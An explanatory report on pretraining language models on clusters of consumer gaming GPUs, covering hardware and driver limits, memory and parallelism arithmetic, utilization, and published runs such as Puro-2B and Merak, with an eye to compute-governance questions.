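# Training large language models on clusters of gaming GPUs: published runs, utilization and limits

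## What separates gaming GPUs from data-centre GPUs in training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model on a very large body of text, and fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further. Both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. NVIDIA, the main supplier, sells GeForce RTX cards for gaming and data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and the H200, for servers. The data-centre GPUs cost several times as much.

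Gaming cards are fast for their price. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the October 2024 price of a server with eight A100s at about five times that of a server with eight RTX 4090s. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) pretrained a two-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s. At hourly costs of $0.31 for a 5090 and $4.00 for an H200, they got about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar from the gaming card. This comparison somewhat favours the 5090, because the $0.31 covers their own hardware and electricity spread over five years, while the $4.00 is a public rental price that includes the provider's profit. Even so, the gap is wide enough to raise the question of what limits the use of gaming cards for large models.

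The question also matters beyond university budgets, because a government that wanted to train a model secretly might use gaming cards, which anyone can buy. To judge how far it would get, we need to know which limits are physical and which come from software or contracts.

### The hardware

The RTX figures in this table come from NVIDIA's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture*, and the A100 and H200 figures from Luo, Cui and colleagues.

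| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | A100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.94 TB/s | 1.01 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 71.2 | 165.2 | 209.5 | 312 | 989.5 |
| 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | none | 330.3 | 419 | none | 1,979 |
| Link, both directions together | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 600 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
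| Power | 350 W | 450 W | 575 W | 400 W | 700 W |

A TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The peaks are "dense" figures, which assume that the chip multiplies every entry of a matrix. NVIDIA also advertises figures twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero and the chip can skip them. The 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits on its H200 page is one of these doubled figures. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature.

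The 4090 and 5090 are not far behind the A100, an older data-centre GPU, in arithmetic speed. The 5090 has two thirds of the A100's peak 16-bit throughput, and the 4090 has a little over half. But the 4090 has less than a third of the A100's memory and about a ninth of its interconnect bandwidth.

### Limits that NVIDIA sets on GeForce cards

Part of the gap in arithmetic speed is deliberate. Most of the computation in training runs on tensor cores, which NVIDIA describes as units that multiply small matrices and add up the products in a single instruction. The inputs usually have 16 bits each, but adding thousands of terms in 16 bits loses the small ones to rounding, so training software normally keeps the running sum in 32 bits. On GeForce cards this halves the speed. A 4090 peaks at 330.3 TFLOP/s with 16-bit sums and at 165.2 with 32-bit sums. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs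 with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the 4090's computing power comparable to the A100's, which is true only of the 4090's peak with 16-bit sums.

Luo, Cui and colleagues describe the halving as artificial, and NVIDIA's specifications support this. The RTX 3090 Ti and the A40, a server card, use the same chip with the same number of working core clusters, 84. NVIDIA's *Ada GPU Architecture* lists a 16-bit peak of 80 TFLOP/s for the gaming card and 149.7 for the server card. In the newest generation, the RTX 5090 shares its chip with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, according to Chips and Cheese's technical article *Blackwell*. The workstation card has 11% more working clusters (188 to the 5090's 170), but its 16-bit peak is 2.4 times as high. However, the L40, a server card on the 4090's chip, has about the same 16-bit rate per cluster as the 4090, so the difference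 is not strictly between gaming and server products.

For 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums, NVIDIA's Ada document lists the 4090 at 660.6 TFLOP/s, but the later Blackwell document lists it at 330.3. The table uses the later figure, which fits the card's 16-bit arithmetic, where 32-bit sums run at half the rate of 16-bit sums. This choice affects later calculations.

NVIDIA has also restricted how gaming cards exchange data. GPUs in data-centre servers use NVLink, a direct connection. Two RTX 3090s can be joined with an NVLink bridge, but the 4090 and 5090 have no connector for one. They have to use PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and its server, and NVIDIA's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards over PCIe. Each transfer therefore goes through the server's main memory, which takes two copies instead of one.

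Luo, Cui and colleagues measured the effect of this block by comparing NVIDIA's driver with a modified one on the same servers. The modified driver raised one-way bandwidth between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB/s and cut the delay from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds. When all eight cards in a server combined their results, the rate rose from 14.75 to 27.34 GB/s. NVIDIA also blocks direct transfers between a gaming card and the network adapter, and removing that block raised the rate across three servers from 8.87 to 19.93 GB/s. The software restrictions therefore roughly halved transfer rates in these tests. Their training recipe also runs on the unmodified driver, with slower communication between servers. They warn that on processors that switch poorly between PCIe slots, heavy traffic can cause congestion and make direct transfers slower than indirect ones. The rest of the gap to NVLink is due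 to hardware, because a PCIe 5.0 slot carries at most 64 GB/s each way with any driver.

The last restriction is NVIDIA's driver licence. Clause 2.8 of the 25 February 2025 version licenses GeForce software only for GeForce cards that the user owns, and not for "datacenter deployment". Users may not bypass technical limits in the software (clause 2.6) or modify the parts that NVIDIA delivers in binary form (clause 2.3), although they may change whatever it delivers as source code (clause 1.1). A separate GeForce licence that NVIDIA keeps online also excludes data centres, except for blockchain processing. Neither licence defines a data centre, so it is unclear whether a dozen servers in a university machine room would count.

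These licence terms have had some effect on the market, and Luo, Cui and colleagues blame them for the lack of any widely available public rental of 5090s. But they look like a weak obstacle to a government, because they cover the driver and not the sale of the card, the main consequence of a breach is that the licence ends, and a GeForce card works as well in a data centre as it does in a home.

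### The arithmetic of a training step

In each training step, the software runs a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model's layers in order. This forward pass predicts every next token, and the software scores the predictions against the real text. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute each parameter's gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would have altered the score. Finally, an optimizer changes every parameter a little. The usual optimizer, Adam, bases each change on two running averages, one of the parameter's past gradients and one of their squares.

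In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice that, since every layer has to compute gradients for its own weights and also for the layer before it. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for a run with N parameters and D training tokens the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

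By this rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The estimate leaves out the compute for comparing tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

### Memory

A card with too little memory cannot hold the model, whereas slow arithmetic only lengthens a run. In mixed-precision training, where most of the arithmetic is in 16 bits, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight that receives the updates, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. The training state therefore takes 16 bytes per parameter before the model processes any text. Other optimizers and number formats change this figure. Luo, Gao and colleagues use the 16-byte rule to calculate that a model with 8 billion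 parameters needs 128 GB and one with 32 billion needs 512 GB.

The training state of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, which the training state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model would fill. An A100 cannot hold 112 GB either, and an H200 can hold the training state of a model with just under 9 billion parameters. Every laboratory that trains large models splits them over many chips, but with gaming cards the model must be split into more pieces, and the cards exchange data more slowly.

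Besides the training state, memory must hold the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. For Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B model, Luo, Gao and colleagues put the activations at 68 GB for a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens.

Activation recomputation removes most of that storage. The software keeps only the input to each layer and repeats the layer's forward computation when the backward pass reaches it. It then stores 2 × s × b × h bytes per layer, where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences and h the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this reduces the 68 GB to about 4 GB. Recomputation sends nothing over the links, but it adds a second forward pass, so the hardware performs 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6. This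 is still worthwhile on a 4090, where Luo, Gao and colleagues found that recomputing a layer was 2.37 to 5.75 times faster than fetching its saved activations from main memory.

Offloading is the other way to work around a card's limited memory. It keeps part of the training state in the server's main memory or on disk and moves it to the GPU when needed. Each layer's weights travel over PCIe when the GPU reaches that layer, and its gradients travel back. For 7 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights alone are 14 GB, which takes at least 0.44 seconds over PCIe 4.0 in each pass. The server's CPU often runs the optimizer, and does so slowly. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite 9.6 seconds for one update of a 32-billion-parameter model. Some systems hide the delay by letting the GPUs begin the next step with weights that are one update old.

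### Splitting a model over several cards

The forms of parallelism differ mainly in how much data the cards must exchange. One example is a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, trained on eight RTX 5090s in one server with NVIDIA's unmodified driver. Between updates, it processes 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about a million tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 26 seconds if all eight cards run at their 16-bit peak. The transfer times below are estimates based on rates that Luo, Cui and colleagues measured. The estimates leave out the time software can save by overlapping some transfers with computation.

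Data parallelism gives every card, or every group of cards, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The cards combine their gradients once per step. Here the gradients are 14 GB, and each card must send nearly twice that amount in a standard exchange, which takes about 1.7 seconds. This is tolerable next to 26 seconds of arithmetic. But plain data parallelism doesn't reduce the memory needed on each card, which remains the full 112 GB.

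Sharding addresses that by storing a different slice of the training state on each card. With eight cards the slice is 14 GB, which would fit even on a 24 GB card and leave some room for activations. If the software shards only the optimizer values, the traffic stays about the same as before. If it shards the weights too, every card has to gather each layer's weights from the others before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. It repeats this for every micro-batch, the portion of the batch that a card processes at one time. On servers with consumer cards, this communication can take up most of the training time. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DeepSpeed, Microsoft's widely used library for sharded training, spent about 70% of the training time on communication.

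Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across the cards, so each card computes part of the layer's result and the cards must add the parts together before continuing. In the common scheme, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, each time exchanging activations for the whole sequence, about 34 MB in the example. Over 32 layers and 256 sequences, this comes to 1,100 GB. The exchange would take around 130 seconds at the measured rate, five times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed, and about 70 seconds with direct transfers between the cards. Over an A100's NVLink, at its theoretical 300 GB/s in each direction, it would take between 6 and 7 seconds. Sun and colleagues therefore consider tensor parallelism suitable only for GPUs with fast links such as NVLink, and Luo, Cui and colleagues did not use it.

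Pipeline parallelism gives each card a block of successive layers, here four. A card passes the activations from its last layer to the next card and later receives gradients of the same size back. At each boundary between two cards, this traffic totals 67 MB per sequence and 17 GB per step, which takes about half a second to transfer if nothing else is using the connection. Pipeline parallelism puts the least traffic on the links of all these methods, and Sun and colleagues rank it the same way.

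The drawback of a pipeline is idle time. The last card has nothing to do until the first activations reach it, and the first card waits at the end of its forward work for gradients to come back. In a simple schedule with S stages and M micro-batches, the idle share of the time is:

(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

With eight stages, the cards are idle for less than 3% of the time if there are 256 micro-batches, but 47% if there are only eight. A large cluster tends towards the higher figure because it runs many pipelines side by side, and each receives a smaller share of the batch. The formula also assumes that all stages take equally long, but the final layer needs more computation than the others because it scores every word piece in the vocabulary. Luo, Gao and colleagues put the idle share in existing schedules at up to 30%. Sun and colleagues point out that in the common schedules the first card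 must also keep the activations of several micro-batches in memory while it waits, and a 24 GB card has little room for them.

Large runs combine these methods. With NVLink, developers can use tensor parallelism inside a server and the less demanding forms between servers. On gaming cards, the practical combination is pipeline and data parallelism, with sharding of at least the optimizer values. Luo, Cui and colleagues chose this combination for their 5090s.

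### Model FLOP utilization

Communication, idle stages and slow memory all keep a cluster below its peak speed. The standard measure of the result is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the useful arithmetic that a system performs per second as a share of the hardware's stated peak. With the 6ND rule it is:

MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU)

Suppose eight RTX 4090s train a 7-billion-parameter model at 12,000 tokens per second in total. The useful arithmetic is 504 TFLOP/s, which is 38% of the combined 16-bit peak of 1,322 TFLOP/s, so the MFU is 38%. At that speed, the 140-billion-token run from the earlier example would take about 135 days.

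MFU counts only 6 FLOP per parameter per token as useful work. If the software recomputes all activations, the hardware does 8 FLOP for every 6 counted, so MFU cannot exceed 75% even if the tensor cores are never idle. MFU also depends on the peak throughput used as the denominator. Measured against the 4090's peak of 330.3 TFLOP/s with 16-bit accumulation, the same eight cards at the same speed would have an MFU of 19%.

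## Completed pretraining runs and surveys of academic hardware

A finished model is the strongest evidence that gaming GPUs can pretrain language models, because it shows that the hardware kept working for days or weeks and that the model learned something useful. A speed test lasts only a few steps. The early examples are small, and the largest run described here dates from August 2026.

### BERT on small budgets

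Google's BERT, released in 2018, was the standard model in language research for several years. It learns by filling in words hidden in its training text, and researchers then fine-tune it for tasks such as classifying sentences, since it doesn't write text. The base version has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million. Google trained the base version for four days on 16 TPUs, its own AI chips.

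Some early attempts to train BERT cheaply still needed a large cluster. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes a 12-day run at the Vector Institute in Canada on 32 servers, each with eight low-cost T4 data-centre cards. The servers communicated over an ordinary 10 Gb/s network, and the hardware cost about $600,000.

Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, pretrained a BERT model on one server in one day. The server had eight Titan Vs, desktop cards with 12 GB of memory each that are older than the RTX line. Their model, 24hBERT, is the same size as BERT-large. It scored 81.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 81.5 for Google's BERT-base and 83.0 for BERT-large.

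Much of the saving came from better software and settings. On the same eight cards, Google's code would have needed 26 days to train the large model on 256 million examples, while the researchers' code, using much larger batches, needed 2.4 days. The researchers also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to fall to zero at 24 hours. They estimated that a run cost $50 to $100, but to find these settings they tried 108 combinations, stopping the bad ones after 3 or 12 hours.

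A year later, in *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) limited training to one day on one GPU. With an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, they reached a GLUE score of 78.3, while BERT-base scored 80.9 under the same test conditions. The original BERT recipe, cut to fit the same one-day limit, scored 52.0. The many smaller and faster designs they tried barely helped, because a smaller model processes more text but learns less from each token. Results improved when they made each step faster at the same model size, chose better text and adjusted the training schedule. At peak speed, the card could have performed 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the day, less than 1% of what Google's TPUs could have performed in BERT's original run.

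Neither of these runs had to split the model across cards, which is the harder problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 340-million-parameter model takes 5.4 GB and fits on a single card.

### The hardware that academics have

Published runs on gaming cards come mostly from universities, so their size depends on the hardware universities own. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. The sample is small, and it isn't random because the survey spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

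The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090, the A6000 (a workstation card with 48 GB) and the A100. Access to data-centre GPUs was about 50% more common than access to desktop or workstation cards, which suggests that many academics who publish on gaming cards use them for lack of money rather than lack of alternatives in principle. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said that their institution's cluster could not run a job across several servers. Only 17% reported pretraining models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

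Given these habits and budgets, the shortage of large published runs is weak evidence of what the cards can do. A government would not face the same limits on money or the number of cards.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to pretrain well-known models. They did not finish any of these runs. For each model and server, they found the largest micro-batch that fitted in memory, timed three forward and backward passes and three updates on random data, and scaled the total time up to the length of the original run. They repeated this for up to 22 combinations of sharding, offloading and activation recomputation and kept the fastest. The table gives their estimates in days for Pythia, a family of open models each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

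| Model size | 1 RTX 3090 | 2 RTX 3090s | 4 RTX 3090s | 8 RTX 3090s | 8 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 41 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 151 | 69 | 35 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 370 | 109 | 77 | 30 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,515 | 1,040 | 485 | 177 | 35 |
| 6.9 billion | does not fit | 7,157 | 1,769 | 1,250 | 77 |

Some of the times in the table are too short to be right. By the researchers' count, the 1-billion-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but eight RTX 3090s at their 16-bit peak of 71.2 TFLOP/s perform only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. The nine days listed for A100s would also require nearly 100% of those cards' peak, which is unrealistic, so the error is probably in the measurement or the extrapolation rather than in the 3090.

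The 3090 falls further behind the A100 on the larger model. An A100 has 4.4 times the peak 16-bit speed of a 3090. Eight 3090s take 3.3 times as long as eight A100s to train the 1-billion-parameter model, but 16 times as long to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 3090's small memory and slow links limit training of the larger model.

Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of 1,250 days reflects what standard software could do in 2024 without pipeline parallelism, and is not a fixed limit of the card. They left out pipeline parallelism, the method that needs the least communication between GPUs, because it requires code written for each model.

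The title of their study comes from a price comparison. A desktop computer with two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would train the 1-billion-parameter model in 108 days. A server with four H100s cost $130,000 and would take eight days. For small models, researchers can therefore shorten training by spending more on hardware. The 6.9-billion-parameter model would take more than three years on a whole server of 3090s, and would be of little use by then.

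### How Puro-2B was trained

Puro-2B is much larger than the models in the BERT runs. It comes from the Tsinghua University group whose bandwidth tests and price comparison appear in the previous section. Luo, Cui and colleagues slightly changed the design of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained the resulting model of about 2 billion parameters from random weights on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Yanfu Investments provided the computing resources.

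The run's first phase used 24 RTX 5090s in three servers and processed 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days. The second phase expanded to 96 cards and processed another 960 billion in 7.2 days. The two phases took 22,514 GPU-hours in total, which the group values at about $6,900.

Most of the text came from public datasets. The first phase used mainly English web pages, and the second had a larger share of mathematics and code. In the second phase, the group ordered the text within each dataset so that higher-rated material came later. The released model is an average of six copies of the weights saved near the end of training.

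#### Network and parallelism

Although the cards are consumer products, the group connected the servers with InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers and data centres, at 400 Gb/s per server. That is 40 times the speed of the network in the Vector Institute's BERT run, but the eight cards in each server still share only 50 GB/s in each direction. Half the cards in each server could reach the network adapter directly, while traffic from the other half had to cross the link between the server's two processors.

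The modified drivers described in the previous section also helped. The gain was largest among four cards connected to the same processor, where the rate for combining results rose from 16.3 to 46.3 GB/s.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 32 GB, the entire memory of an RTX 5090, so the group had to split even this small model. They ran 12 copies on 24 cards, with each copy split as a pipeline across two neighbouring cards in the same server, and sharded the optimizer state across the copies. They did not use tensor parallelism.

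The output layer takes as much computation as several ordinary layers, so splitting the model's 28 layers evenly would have left some cards waiting. The group instead put 18 layers on the first card in each pipeline and 10 layers plus the output layer on the second. On 96 cards, the group ran 24 copies of the model, each split across four cards, with the output layer and one ordinary layer on the last card.

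#### 8-bit arithmetic

The RTX 5090's peak throughput is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so rounding is coarse. The group's software gives a separate scale to every 128 neighbouring activations and to every 128-by-128 block of weights. With one scale for a whole matrix, a few very large entries would reduce the precision of the ordinary ones.

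About 72% of the arithmetic ran in 8 bits. Attention ran in 16 bits, and the weights and optimizer values were stored in 16 or 32 bits.

Luo, Cui and colleagues trained models of five sizes in both formats to measure the effect of the rounding. The 8-bit versions were slightly worse at predicting text, a gap that about 2% more compute would close. At 1.7 billion parameters, 8-bit training ran 36% faster. These test runs used 20 tokens per parameter, while Puro-2B used about 700, so the group had to assume that the gap stays small in a much longer run.

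#### Throughput on 24 and 96 cards

The cards sustained a median of 238 TFLOP/s each in the first phase. The group reports this as 73% MFU, measured against a peak that mixes the 8-bit and 16-bit figures. The second phase used four times as many cards, but the rate per card fell 19% to 192 TFLOP/s, so training ran about 3.2 times as fast.

Luo, Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to gradient exchange. Both phases used batches of 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so with 96 cards, each card did only a quarter as much arithmetic per step. The time spent exchanging gradients did not shrink in proportion, so it took up a larger share of each step.

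The longer pipelines probably contributed too. Each copy of the model processed two sequences at a time, which gives 64 micro-batches per step on 24 cards and 32 on 96. The share of time the cards sit idle rises from 1.5% with two stages to 8.6% with four, according to the formula for a simple pipeline. That would account for more than a third of the fall if the stages were balanced.

This loss comes from spreading a fixed amount of work over more cards. A larger model would give each card more arithmetic per step, but it would also need more memory and pipeline stages. Puro-2B doesn't show which effect would be larger.

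### Compute and quality of Puro-2B

There are two ways to calculate the compute that went into the model. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.68 × 10²² FLOP.

Multiplying GPU time by speed gives a second estimate of the training compute. The first phase took 6,009 GPU-hours at 238 TFLOP/s, or 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the second took 16,505 GPU-hours at 192 TFLOP/s, or 1.14 × 10²² FLOP. The sum is 1.66 × 10²², within 2% of the first estimate. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the group calculated its TFLOP/s figures by dividing a theoretical count of the model's operations by the measured time. But their agreement confirms that the reported tokens, hours and speeds are consistent. The total is a very small fraction of the compute used in frontier-scale training.

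Luo, Cui and colleagues tested Puro-2B and other small models on 15 benchmarks, four in mathematics and programming and eleven in reasoning and knowledge. The table gives each model's average scores in percent and the group's estimate of the compute cost of its final training run.

| Model | Mathematics and code | Reasoning and knowledge | All 15 | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.3 | 60.5 | 55.1 | $84,000 |
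| Puro-2B, shorter run | 38.6 | 61.7 | 55.5 | $4,400 |
| Puro-2B | 43.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | $6,900 |
| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.8 | $48,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 | 65.5 | 60.7 | $217,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 | 67.8 | 65.3 | $479,000 |

Puro-2B falls about midway between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models that Alibaba released in 2024. It is well behind Qwen3-1.7B, whose design it shares. The model from the shorter run, which used half as much text in the second phase, roughly matches Qwen2-1.5B.

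The group ran these tests itself and did not check all of the training text for benchmark questions. Such questions could have raised the scores, especially if they were common in the highly rated text used at the end of training. Puro-2B is still clearly a working model. After further fine-tuning on mathematics and code, its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, rose from 60% to 76%.

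The gaming cards account for only part of the difference in cost. The group's estimate for Qwen2-1.5B implies about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly four times Puro-2B's total, so a good part of the saving came from using less compute, with better data and methods than Alibaba had in 2024. The Qwen figures also assume rented H100s, while the Puro-2B figure is based on the group's own costs.

YuLan-Mini is a better comparison for judging gaming cards. Its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens using 48 A800s, a data-centre GPU. By the 6ND rule, its training compute was about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as Puro-2B's, and its average score is one point higher. The data and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that gaming cards or 8-bit arithmetic badly damaged Puro-2B's result.

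### What the $6,900 leaves out

The $6,900 is the price of repeating the final run once, with the data ready and every setting known. Luo, Cui and colleagues say plainly that it excludes:

- failed and exploratory runs, and the smaller experiments behind the choice of settings and data
- collecting and processing the training text
- networking, storage and CPU time
- evaluation, later fine-tuning and the researchers' labour

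The runs excluded from the headline figure used more computing time than the final run. The group ran the full second phase at least twice to compare ways of ordering the data, and it also trained the shorter version. Together with the first phase, these runs took at least 47,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the headline figure of 22,514. That total excludes several smaller experiments.

The hourly rate also assumes that the cards stay in use for five years. The group estimates that an eight-card server costs about $1,763 a month. At that rate, the twelve servers of the second phase would cost about $1.27 million over five years. A laboratory that used the cards only to train one such model would pay far more than $6,900.

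The reported days may also understate how long the run took. The GPU-hours count only active training, and dividing them by the number of cards gives exactly the 10.4 and 7.2 days. Time lost to crashes or repairs would not appear in these figures, so they don't show how reliable gaming cards are under constant load, which is one of the things a long run could test.

### How large a model the run tested

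Using a small model made the run much easier on gaming cards. Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that Luo, Cui and colleagues treat as compute-optimal. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 1.68 × 10²² FLOP would train a model with about 12 billion parameters on roughly 240 billion tokens.

Such a model would have a training state of around 190 GB, six times the memory of an RTX 5090. Training it would require longer pipelines or heavier sharding, and more traffic between the cards. Training a small model for longer let the group use the same compute while avoiding most of these problems. A small model is also cheaper to use, which is a good reason to choose one on any hardware, but the group names the 5090's memory and communication limits as reasons too. It warns that a larger model or cluster would need a new memory and communication design.

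Puro-2B is therefore good evidence that nearly a hundred gaming cards can complete a trillion-token run. It is much weaker evidence about large models.

### The completed runs compared

The FLOP figures for 24hBERT and Puro-2B in this table come from the 6ND rule. The token count for 24hBERT is based on about 23,000 updates of 4,096 sequences, each 128 tokens long. The figures for the one-card BERT are upper limits based on the card's peak speed.

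| Model | Cards | Parameters | Tokens | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24hBERT (2021) | 8 Titan Vs | 340 million | 12 billion | 1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| One-card BERT (2022) | 1 RTX 2080 Ti | about 110 million | under 8 billion | 1 | under 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Puro-2B, shorter run (2026) | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 919 billion | 14.0 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 17.6 | 1.7 × 10²² |

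No run in the table used more compute than Puro-2B, which used nearly 700 times as much as 24hBERT. The table is not exhaustive, and larger runs may well exist, for example in Chinese-language reports or among image models.

Luo, Cui and colleagues note that the several other low-cost language models they discuss generally relied on data-centre accelerators. Their own previous model, Kaiyuan-2B, was trained on Huawei's Ascend 910A chips. The studies of consumer cards they cite mostly test whether a training method works or how fast it runs, and do not release a model trained on trillions of tokens.

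### Runs that nobody publishes

The published record is missing failed runs as well as some successful ones. A group that loses weeks to faulty cards or unstable training has little to publish, so the finished runs probably make the work look easier than it is. The Puro-2B report is unusually open about its methods and costs, but even it gives no total for its failed runs.

Private and commercial runs are missing for other reasons. A company gains little by describing its training methods, and one that runs GeForce cards in a data centre would reveal a breach of NVIDIA's driver licence by publishing. A secret government programme would not publish. The largest published run is therefore a lower bound on what someone has already done with gaming cards. An investment firm sponsored the Tsinghua group, and the group checked its hourly rate with private computing providers, so at least some hardware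 of this kind exists outside universities.

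## Short throughput experiments on clusters of 64 cards

Puro-2B has only 2 billion parameters, so evidence about larger models has to come from short throughput tests. In these tests, researchers train a large model on a cluster for about a hundred steps, time the steps, and then discard the model, which has learned almost nothing. Two Chinese groups have done this on 64 gaming cards, one with models of up to 20 billion parameters and the other with models of up to 34 billion. Their results show how fast such a cluster could train a model if it ran for weeks or months without trouble.

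### Idle time in a pipeline

Both groups built on pipeline parallelism, which suits slow links because the cards exchange data only at the boundaries between their blocks of layers. The drawback is that each card sits idle part of the time. Counting how long each card waits gives the formula for the idle share.

Let t be the time one card needs to run one micro-batch forward and backward through its own layers. With M micro-batches, every card has M × t of work per step. In a pipeline of S cards, the last card cannot start until the first micro-batch has passed forward through the S − 1 cards before it. When the last card finishes, the final gradients still have to travel back through those S − 1 cards. The two delays add up to S − 1 forward passes and S − 1 backward passes, or (S − 1) × t. The whole step therefore takes (M + S − 1) × t, and the idle share is:

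(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

Suppose 64 cards form eight pipelines of eight cards each, and every micro-batch is one sequence. If the batch has 128 sequences, each pipeline gets 16 of them and its cards are idle for 7/23 of the time, or 30%. If the batch has only 32 sequences, each pipeline gets four and the idle share is 7/11, or 64%.

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of pipeline on a server of P100 data-centre cards without NVLink, so all traffic went over PCIe. With 32 micro-batches, a 24-layer language model trained 3.3 times as fast on eight cards as on two. The formula predicts a speedup of 3.4 if communication takes no time, so the slow links barely slowed training. The paper also calls the idle time negligible once there are four micro-batches per card. That seems generous, since the formula still gives 18% idle time for eight cards and 32 micro-batches, but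 a card waiting for gradients can use some of that time to recompute its activations, which doesn't require data from the next card.

### Merak on 64 RTX 3090s

In *Merak*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this idea at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. Their cluster had 16 servers with four RTX 3090s each. The cards within a server communicated over PCIe 3.0, which is older and slower than the latest version the 3090 supports, and the servers were connected by 100 Gb/s InfiniBand. They timed GPT-style models with 1.4, 2.5, 8.3 and 20 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and averaged each result over 100 steps.

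Merak reduces waste in three ways, the first of which is a new pipeline schedule. If the forward pass and the recomputation of activations each take one unit of time and the backward pass takes two, each card in an ordinary eight-stage pipeline waits for 28 units per step. Recomputing during the wait cuts this to 21. Merak also skips recomputation on the last card, whose activations are still in memory when the backward pass starts, and rearranges the work around it. This cuts the wait to 18 units. In tests with 4 to 64 stages, the new schedule shortened steps by 19% to 22%.

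The second method uses spare memory on cards late in the pipeline. These cards hold fewer micro-batches at once than cards at the front, so they can keep more activations and recompute less. On eight cards, this made training the 2.5-billion-parameter model 13% faster than with the best ordinary setting.

The third method speeds up tensor parallelism, which Lai and colleagues needed for their two larger models despite the slow links. Merak splits each micro-batch in half, so the cards can transfer data for one half while computing on the other. This was 1.46 to 1.57 times as fast as ordinary tensor parallelism. The method also worked across servers, because the network was not much slower than the PCIe links inside each server.

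Merak was 1.18 to 1.61 times as fast as the best of three competing systems, DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and PaddlePaddle. Lai and colleagues tuned the settings of each competitor, so the comparison looks fair. The gains were largest for the 20-billion-parameter model, where the competitors spent much of their time waiting for tensor-parallel exchanges. That model did not run on 16 cards with any of the systems. Its training state takes 320 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves little of the 16 cards' 384 GB for activations and buffers.

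These ratios are weak evidence of how well Merak used the hardware, because the competitors may have used it badly. One of the eight-card tests gives an absolute speed of 7.72 sequences per second for the 2.5-billion-parameter model. By the 6ND rule, this is about 15 TFLOP/s per card, roughly a fifth of the 3090's 16-bit peak.

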